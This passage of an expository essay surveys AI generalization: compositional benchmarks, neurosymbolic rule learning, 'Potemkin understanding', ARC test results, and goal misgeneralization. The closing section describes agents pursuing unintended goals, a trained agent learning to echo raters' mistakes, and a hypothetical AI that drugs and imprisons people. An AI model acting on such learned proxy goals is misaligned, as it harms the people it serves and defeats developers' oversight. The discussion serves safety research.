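| "Around right" | "Around left", "opposite right" and similar commands, but never "around right" | 2.5% |

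Almost every part of a command in the random test also appeared in training, usually several times, so a network could succeed by reassembling familiar pieces. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) suggests that the random test measures only "weak systematicity", the ability to handle new sentences whose words all appear in familiar positions.

### Practising composition

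In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later presented a training method that overcame many of these failures. They first tested 25 people on a small invented language in which each instruction stood for a sequence of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green one, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The participants studied 14 examples, then responded to 10 new instructions. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time.

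Lake and Baroni trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a long series of small languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. For each language, the network received study examples and a question, and had to produce the answer. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had to work out each new language from the study examples. Training a network on many tasks so that it can learn new ones is called meta-learning.

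The best version answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable response. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its possible responses, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had added such mistakes to the training answers at roughly the human rate, so this resemblance is weaker evidence than it may seem. A related method brought errors below 1% on the "jump" test in SCAN.

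In November 2026, Willkomm and colleagues disputed Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They reproduced the high scores, with 95.2% on 2,000 new questions, but found that 178 of the benchmark's 200 grammars used a combination of rule forms that had already appeared in training. Only one grammar contained an entirely new form.

Willkomm and colleagues' strongest test used two functions that the network could learn from its study examples. Function f reverses the order of its arguments, and g keeps it. They asked the network questions that used three functions in a row. They also split each question into two parts, asking for the inner expression on its own and for the outer function applied to the correct inner result.

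| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| f, f, f | 100% |
| f, g, f: both parts, asked separately | 98.8% |
| f, g, f: whole question | 0% |
| g, f, g: both parts, asked separately | 100% |
| g, f, g: whole question | 2.6% |

(In the mixed questions, the function that appears twice also came first in the grammar's list of rules.)

The network usually answered the f, g, f questions as if they were f, f, f. A program that applied the rules for f and g could not fail this way, because the answer to the whole follows from the answers to the parts. These questions were not longer than the training questions, and they used familiar forms of rule. A version of Lake and Baroni's original network trained without human mistakes also failed.

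Other tests support the same explanation. The network was right 95% of the time when a rule combined familiar components in a new way, but at most 45% of the time when a rule broke a regularity of the training grammars, such as where a function word goes. This gap appeared even though the study examples showed both kinds of rule equally often. In one episode, the examples implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network reproduced all the examples but answered "dax" with a single colour, which is what every basic word had meant in training.

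Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fits new symbols into familiar structures and does not infer the rules. Their finding is good evidence against treating the benchmark score as proof of rule learning, but nobody has tested whether people would do better on the same questions. The finding also does not refute Lake and Baroni's claim that the network resembles people, since people also got about a fifth of the original questions wrong.

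More varied training might remove these particular failures. In a version of the method for visual puzzles, which Willkomm and colleagues cite, accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when training excluded demonstrations of two-step ones. This suggests that training on shorter combinations helps with longer ones, but that the skill depends heavily on such training.

Other recent methods do well on SCAN with more help. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, which scored 99.59% after training on random grammars, without any SCAN examples. But it received SCAN's grammar at test time, so it had to apply the rules, not discover them. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that other methods with near-perfect scores need either extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown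 to work at a larger scale.

These networks are all tiny compared with current language models, so their failures do not show what those models can do. *CompoST* (2025) moves from artificial languages to pretrained language models and tests whether they can interpret questions to a structured database that combine familiar elements in new ways. Willkomm and colleagues cite earlier reports that large language models also answered the parts correctly but the whole incorrectly, and suggest that wide training data may hide the same weakness in larger models, but their experiments do not test this.

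### Rules on top of neural perception

Neurosymbolic systems use neural networks to interpret raw data, then reason about the results with explicit rules. *World2Rules* (2026) describes one that learns safety rules for aviation.

1. Pretrained models turn the data into facts and examples in Prolog, a logic programming language.
2. The system checks each set of extracted statements and discards any with invalid syntax or meaning.
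3. It discards sets that contradict themselves and merges the others. If the merged sets contradict one another, it removes examples until they no longer do.
4. An ILP learner infers rules from what remains.
5. The system drops rules with too little support in the data. The developers then test the surviving rules on other datasets.

A system might infer the rule that two aircraft are in danger if both are on the same runway. Logically, the rule covers every pair of aircraft on every runway, including runways built after the system was trained. But the system also has to recognise when an aircraft is on a runway, and it does this with an ordinary error rate.

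Logic also does not guarantee that the learned rule is true. It guarantees that a conclusion is correct if the rule and all the facts it uses are correct. The probability of a wrong conclusion is therefore at most

p + r

where p is the probability that at least one of the relevant facts is wrong, and r is the probability that the rule gives a wrong answer when the facts are right. If a rule uses three facts, each wrong 2% of the time, p is at most 6%. If the rule itself fails in 1% of cases, the system is wrong at most 7% of the time. All of these figures come from data, so they may not hold when the source of the data changes.

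The consistency checks in *World2Rules* catch errors that lead to contradictions, but if the pretrained models always mistook one taxiway for a runway, the facts could be consistent and still wrong. When the system removes examples to restore consistency, it might also delete a rare but genuine exception, and in aviation the rare cases may matter most.

People can read the rules a symbolic system learns and look for errors in them, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. Ilievski and colleagues see neurosymbolic AI as a promising way to combine this advantage with the flexibility of neural networks. But they note that methods based on explicit knowledge work only where people can formalise the subject with reasonable effort, and that these methods have not matched the range of large language models.

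Some systems learn perception and rules together. In 2021 Wang-Zhou Dai and Stephen Muggleton described one that learns from pictures of handwritten digits and the result of a calculation on them, such as their sum, without labels for the individual digits. A neural network estimates which digit each picture shows. The system then searches for a program and a reading of the digits that together give the right result, and trains the network further on that reading.

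A neurosymbolic system can give correct answers without having learned the right concepts. Suppose a network reads pictures of 0s and 1s, a rule uses its readings, and the training labels record only whether the two digits in a pair are the same. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system will still get every answer right. Emanuele Marconato and others call this a "reasoning shortcut". The error appears when someone uses the same network to add the digits, because two 0s now make 2. Labelling a few individual pictures would have prevented it.

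## What a passed test shows about a person and about a model

A student who can define a haiku and sort a few poems correctly almost certainly knows what a haiku is. Teachers can rely on such short tests because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A language model that gives the same answers may still be wrong about other poems, because models can make mistakes that no person would make. An extreme case is the network that passes its test even though it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

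### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a formal argument. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.

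A keystone set S is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The set must also be minimal, so that it stops working if the tester drops any question.

For example, a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways. Some think the middle line has 8 syllables, and others think any three short lines will do.

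| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 3-5-3 poem? | Is a 5-6-5 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | No | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that checks only the outer lines | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-7-5 and 3-5-3 poems form a keystone set for these people. Each of them gives the same answer about the 5-6-5 poem as about the 3-5-3 poem, so asking about both would reveal nothing new. But the model passes the keystone test and then accepts the 5-6-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly had nothing behind their facades.

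"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" proves that a keystone set for people is also a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways people can (F_l = F_h). The test also works under weaker conditions: models may have only some of people's misunderstandings, or have others that would not produce correct answers to every keystone question. A tester could also write new questions for models, such as the one about the 5-6-5 poem, but would need to know what mistakes to look for. This is harder to learn about models than about students, because teachers have seen many generations of students' mistakes, while developers replace their models every few months.

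A model's exam score predicts how well it will do on other questions from the same source, but it is doubtful evidence that the model can do the other things a person with the same score could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often this step fails by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones, and edit texts so that they became or stopped being examples.

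| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate overstates how often the models were wrong. Classifying is a choice between yes and no, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task so that guessing would give a rate of 1, but did not change the other two rates. The models were wrong less often when classifying than in the other tasks.

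In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. To find out how common such contradictions are, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means that it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.03. So at least some of the models applied concepts inconsistently, rather than consistently applying a mistaken version of them.

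One objection is that a definition is too easy a keystone. A teacher might not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer tests that also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed were only slightly more likely to answer all of ten further questions correctly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time meets it only about 60% of the time.

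A more serious objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make, but a comparison with human scores would be better evidence. The psychology examples came from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss it in a stranger's account of an argument. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most students who had just read the story of the fortress failed to use it on the tumour problem without a hint. If people often fail to use what they know, a correct definition is not a perfect test of understanding for them either.

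The study's failure rates describe GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period. Nobody seems to have published a repeat using models from 2026, and newer models may do much better. The argument about F_h and F_l does not depend on those rates, but its practical importance does.

### Why planes have wings

Models can also acquire a distinction that earlier ones lacked, between principled and merely statistical links. "Planes have wings" and "planes have passengers" are both generally true statements about a kind, which philosophers and psychologists call "generics". Most people would agree that planes have wings because they are planes (a principled link), but would hesitate to say the same of passengers (a merely statistical link).

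Sandeep Prasada and others have argued that people could not learn this distinction from associations alone, because nothing in the form of the sentences marks it. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether language models had learned it from text. They first asked 84 people to rate 208 generics from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and adding "Because they are airplanes" to the start lowered the rating only to 2.6. The same addition lowered the rating of "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

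Principled properties also tend to be more common than statistical ones, so a model could seem to distinguish the two when its representations only reflect how common each property is. Hu and colleagues measured how closely the representation of a thing matched that of its property in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. The difference between principled and statistical properties almost disappeared once they statistically controlled for how common each property was.

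The researchers could put the questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly. GPT-3.5's ratings barely reflected the distinction once the researchers controlled for how common the property was, but GPT-4's clearly did. GPT-4's answers also correlated more closely with people's across items (0.61, against 0.49 for GPT-3.5). The researchers had tested the six older models through their representations instead of direct questions, so those models are hard to compare with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is fairer because both answered the same questions.

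Hu and colleagues first presented this work at a conference in 2024, so GPT-4 is the newest model in it. Their result shows that a system trained mostly on text can reproduce a distinction that some psychologists thought could not be learned from associations, but it does not show that GPT-4 reasons about causes as people do. The test consists of only a few hundred ratings, and a model might pass it and still treat the distinction differently elsewhere.

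In a related study, *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) checked more carefully that their models were ready for the test. They repeated an experiment by Susan Gelman and others on how children extend a new property to a particular animal. Children are most willing to extend it after hearing that all bears have the property, less willing after "bears have it", and least willing after "some bears have it". As in the original experiment, the researchers first checked that their subjects could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". They ran these checks on ten models that accept both images and text, then ran the main experiment on two that did reliably well. Both models showed the same order as the children.

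The checks matter because a model that fails the main test may only have failed to recognise the bear. Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared the two models' internal representations of "every bear" and "all bears" and found them similar, so the pattern did not come from the wording alone.

### Skill, experience and prior knowledge

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had already made a similar argument about games in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), using chess as his example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program may play well because its developers wrote the skill in or because it played millions of games. In either case, its skill is not evidence that it could learn anything else.

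Chollet defines generalization broadly as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He calls it system-centric when the situations are new to the system, and developer-aware when they are new to both the system and its developers. For example, in the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. Each analogy might be new to the program, but Evans knew what such puzzles were like and had built in a way to solve them.

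By this definition, a program that provably sorts every list does not generalize, because nothing about a new list is uncertain. Someone who works with logical rules would call the same program perfectly general.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A classifier that recognizes new photos of cats and dogs generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought only people and perhaps some other animals could do this.

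To measure how well a system generalizes, Chollet compares the skill it reaches with the information it needed to get there. The measure uses algorithmic complexity, H(s), which is the length of the shortest program that produces s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t. For a given task, two of the quantities are

difficulty = H(solution | training solution, learner) / H(solution)

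priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | learner)] / H(solution)

Here the "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough in the final test, the "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and the "learner" is the system before training. Difficulty is the fraction of the solution that the learner and the training solution together don't supply. Priors are the fraction that the learner starts with. Experience is the total amount of new and relevant information the learner receives over all the steps of training, also as a fraction of the solution's length.

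The learner's intelligence is, roughly, the average over many tasks of

skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

(The full formula also weights each task by its importance and each possible course of training by its probability.)

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 1.5 and 0.6, so the learner that needed less experience scores two and a half times as high. A system whose developers wrote in the whole solution scores zero, because it has nothing left to work out and the difficulty is therefore zero.

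A task can be difficult in this sense even if the training examples are simple. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the number −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". "Above zero" is one of the shortest rules that fit, but it gives the wrong answer if the next number is −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would answer correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that looks useless at the time. This is compatible with Wilson's argument that a preference for simple solutions helps large networks generalize, since the preference helps only if the new cases also follow the simple pattern.

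Nobody can use the formula to rank real systems, because no general procedure can calculate algorithmic complexity and nobody knows how much of the solution to an unfamiliar puzzle a person or a large model already has. Chollet therefore also proposed a practical test.

### The ARC tests

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. So that people and machines can be compared fairly, the puzzles require only what Chollet regards as innate human knowledge, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The small number of examples limits the solver's experience. Solvers also have to produce the answer themselves because, as *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) explains,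 systems find shortcuts more easily when they can choose from a list.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them secret, which helps keep those 200 out of training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study by Li and Flanigan in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones.

AI systems did poorly on ARC for several years. The best program in the first competition solved about 21% of the secret puzzles, with three guesses at each. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the best language models of the time scored 10–12% on parts of the test, while people scored up to 84%. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%.

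By then Chollet and others were preparing a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained people solved each puzzle in it. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
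| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with added software, on public puzzles | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard |

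Chollet and others published the o3 score in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), and The Decoder reported the GPT-5.2 score in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gave the March 2026 figure when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected the November scores in two posts that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

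The standard and adapted scores for ARC-AGI-3 measure different things. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports standard scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and adapted scores of at least 96.7%. Most of the points GPT-6 Astra lost in the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing track of its own work rather than from an inability to discover the rules.

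An earlier model showed the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to discarded reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparison between models requires a standard setup. Both positions are reasonable, since OpenAI's adapted setup is closer to the conditions for people, who remember what they were just thinking, while the standard setup tests every company's model the same way.

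ARC Prize also measured how much experience the model needed inside each game. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI.

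This is much better evidence of generalization than a score on familiar questions, because the games were new and the model learned them quickly. In Chollet's terms, though, it measures only part of the denominator. The count of actions includes experience inside a game, but not what the model learned in training or what people learned before playing.

It is also hard to say how new the games were to the developers. They had not seen the secret games, but anyone could study the public ones and build similar games for practice. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in the public rankings. The system did not train on the test games, but its selected entries used a model that Frieder had further trained by reinforcement learning. Such scores are better evidence that a system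 generalizes to new games than that it generalizes to new kinds of game.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and many real situations have neither.

### Did the models find the intended rule?

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked models for their rule as well as the answer (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

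In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Models usually receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, even though the colour numbers are arbitrary. It gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 stated an equally odd rule and got the right answer.

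Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit them. These results are for models that could also write and run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
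| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People worked from images and got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The models' accuracy overstated how often they found the intended rule when they worked from numbers. Their accuracy understated this when they worked from images, because they often found the intended rule but drew the grid incorrectly.

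The difference between o3 and people is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 percentage points. People might also use odd rules if they had to read grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this.

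A model may also not have used its stated rule to find the answer. Beger and colleagues checked this as far as they could without looking inside the model, and the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This shows that the rule and the answer usually agree, but not which the model arrived at first.

An unintended rule that fits the demonstrations is logically valid, but solving an ARC task as intended requires choosing the rule a person would find natural. The choice matters when the details change. For example, renumbering the colours can change the answer of a solver that sorts by colour number, but not of one that removes the top and bottom objects. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models also depend on the usual numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

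These models are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody has published a similar analysis of that model's rules. There is some evidence from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept notes on ARC-AGI-3 in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and what each control did. In a separate setup that let it write code, it built programs that modelled each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened next. A rule that correctly predicts a game's next state is less likely to be an accident of a few examples, because every move tests it again.

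### What different kinds of AI method can do

How much these results change the general comparison between people and machines depends on what one thought machines could not do. Ilievski and colleagues rate three kinds of AI method on ten properties. Statistical methods, including neural networks, infer general patterns from many examples. Analytical methods use explicit rules, programs or causal models. Instance-based methods compare a new case with stored ones, much as exemplar models do. They give a method a plus if it achieves a property and a minus if it does not, with no marks in between.

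| Property | Statistical | Analytical | Instance-based | Statistical rating in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | + | − | − | Stands |
| Ability to approximate any function | + | − | + | Stands |
| Efficiency with large data | + | − | + | Stands |
| Learning from a few examples | − | + | + | Overtaken |
| Robustness to noise and new sources | − | − | + | Partly overtaken |
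| Compositionality | − | + | − | Partly overtaken |
| Handling complex data | + | − | − | Stands |
| Memorising training examples | − | − | + | Doubtful from the start |
| Manipulating explicit knowledge | − | + | − | Overtaken |
| Explainable predictions | − | + | − | Mostly stands |

Downes objects that the paper's case against AI changes when it reaches recent generative models. In his account, it argues that older systems cannot generalize as people do, then that nobody knows how the newer ones generalize. The objection is fair to this table, which gives statistical methods a minus for learning from a few examples, even though Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that large language models have "remarkable capabilities" for it.

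This minus is untenable now that GPT-6.2 Astra solves nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 from a handful of demonstrations each. The model needed an enormous amount of training first, but people also bring years of experience to the test, and Ilievski and colleagues count that experience as part of how people learn from little data.

The table's suggested tests for manipulating explicit knowledge include causal reasoning, argument and theorem proving. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Frieder's agents write down rules for a game, test them with short series of moves, and keep lists of the rules they have confirmed and ruled out.

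The agents write and run programs, but they first have to find the right program, and purely analytical methods are still much worse at that. This weakens any defense of the table that credits analytical methods with the agents' results. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.5% on the competition's ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 91.25% in December 2026. Running code is not always necessary either. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 solved slightly more of the number grids without Python than with it.

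The table's minus for memorising was doubtful from the start, because Zhang and colleagues had already trained networks that memorised random labels. The minus makes more sense as a rating of reliability. A language model may be trained on a fact many times and still get it wrong, while a system that stores the fact can look it up.

Robustness and compositionality are harder to judge. Later vision models matched people on most distorted pictures, but they may have seen some of those distortions before. Success on ARC requires combining familiar ideas in new ways, but the small networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested could handle each part of a question and still fail on the whole. The plus for instance-based methods also depends on a good representation of the cases, as Ilievski and colleagues state in their text. For example, a method that compares photos pixel by pixel will match a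 cow on sand with a camel on sand.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one mark to record both whether a method does something well in tests and whether anyone can guarantee that it will. Statistical methods now do well in tests of several abilities for which they were given a minus, but hardly any of those abilities are guaranteed. A rule for "twice" works with every verb because of how rules work, but a high score on ARC doesn't guarantee success on the next kind of puzzle.

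The same goes for explainable predictions. Models can now output their rules in plain language or as programs that people can check, but people still cannot see why a model produced one program rather than another that fits the same examples.

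## Goal misgeneralization: which goal was learned

Some of the models that solved ARC puzzles found rules that fitted every demonstration but were not the ones the puzzle's designer intended. Similarly, an agent may earn full reward in training while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, and nobody can tell until it reaches a situation where that goal and the intended one require different actions.

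*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defined this problem and gave the first examples in trained systems. Suppose developers train an agent to maximise a reward R, the intended objective, and its environment then changes in some way. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward, R′, its "behavioural objective". The definition excludes failures of capability, in which the agent gets little reward because it wanders about or gets stuck.

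### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

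A simple score would not have shown much of this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin about 59% of the time, but an agent that ignored the coin still got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.6-percentage-point difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slightly more varied training mostly solves the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Rohin Shah and others report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it was.

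The original agents might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since either goal would explain their behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. Agents reached it in 114 runs and kept going right every time.

The training method also produces a "critic", a part of the network that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the part that chose the moves had learned "go right", while the critic had learned something closer to "go to the wall". Neither had learned "get the coin". Such an agent may not have a single goal.

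Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares the hypothesis that an agent was trying to reach a particular place with the hypothesis that it was a "device" with fixed responses to whatever was in front of it. They tested the method on paths they had constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was goal-directed when the path led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% when the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The method needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which are easy to write down for a grid but very hard for a complicated environment.

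### Wrong by whose standard?

"Go right" and "get the coin" required the same moves in every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. In Mitchell's version space, "red" and "red circle" likewise both fit all the examples.

If the developers had wanted an agent that finishes levels, and had used the coin only to mark the finish, the same agent with the same training would have generalized correctly. An agent that stopped halfway through a level to pick up a coin would have been the faulty one. The "mis-" in "misgeneralization" therefore means that the agent learned a different goal from the one the developers intended, not that it made a mistake about its data.

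In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training indicates that this choice was wrong, and the researchers count it as misgeneralization only because they assume the agent was supposed to collect lines.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies (complete ways of choosing actions) are best for both under every distribution the developers train on. The paper proves that a training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside the training distributions if the method could produce any agent that does well in training and the environment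 is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one.

They apply this to honesty, where the rival goal is to say whatever the raters believe. An agent may learn that goal even if the raters judge every training answer correctly, and then repeat the raters' mistakes on harder questions.

The proof assumes that training does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well. Real training methods do, because they have inductive biases, which may favour either goal. The result therefore shows that rewarding behaviour cannot guarantee the right goal, but it does not show how often training produces the wrong one.

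### Was there a concept to misgeneralize?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objects to the term "misgeneralization". In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), he describes two AI systems that tell people jokes and bring them flowers during training, and so seem to want people to be happy.

One system does pursue something like happiness, but its concept of happiness is wrong in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other system had a mixture of desires for things other than happiness, such as energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training. When conditions change, those desires no longer produce kind behaviour, and the system spends its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

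Only the opiates case resembles a person overextending a concept, as a small child does when calling a horse a "dog". Soares compares the other case to human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they had no concept of reproductive fitness for later humans to misapply by inventing condoms. They wanted food and sex, which used to lead to descendants more reliably.

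Soares worries that lumping the two cases together makes both too easy to dismiss. An AI can have an accurate concept of happiness and still pursue something else, so it isn't enough to reply, as people tend to, that a smarter AI will understand what we mean by "happy". GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone does not count as happiness, but questions about the concept test only what an AI knows.

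The replies to the essay show that people were using "generalize" in different senses. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests that Soares treats generalization as something an agent does in its mind, which is close to the process sense. Byrnes uses the word as a neutral description of an agent receiving rewards in some situations and then acting in others, which is closer to the application sense. On his reading, a primate can misgeneralize without having any concept of fitness.

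Byrnes also defends the "mis-", arguing that when a program does Y and its programmer wanted X, the programmer will say it did the wrong thing, and everyone will understand. Another commenter objects that "misgeneralization" still suggests one naturally correct way to generalize, and proposes "malgeneralization" for an outcome that someone merely dislikes, but admits that people might take this to mean malicious generalization.

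In a reply, one of Langosco's coauthors on the definition classifies the cases differently. If the developers rewarded the AI for making people happy, and people in opiate cells count as happy, then the AI is doing well by its training reward. The fault is in the reward, a problem usually called misspecification. Only the AI with the mixture of desires would show goal misgeneralization.

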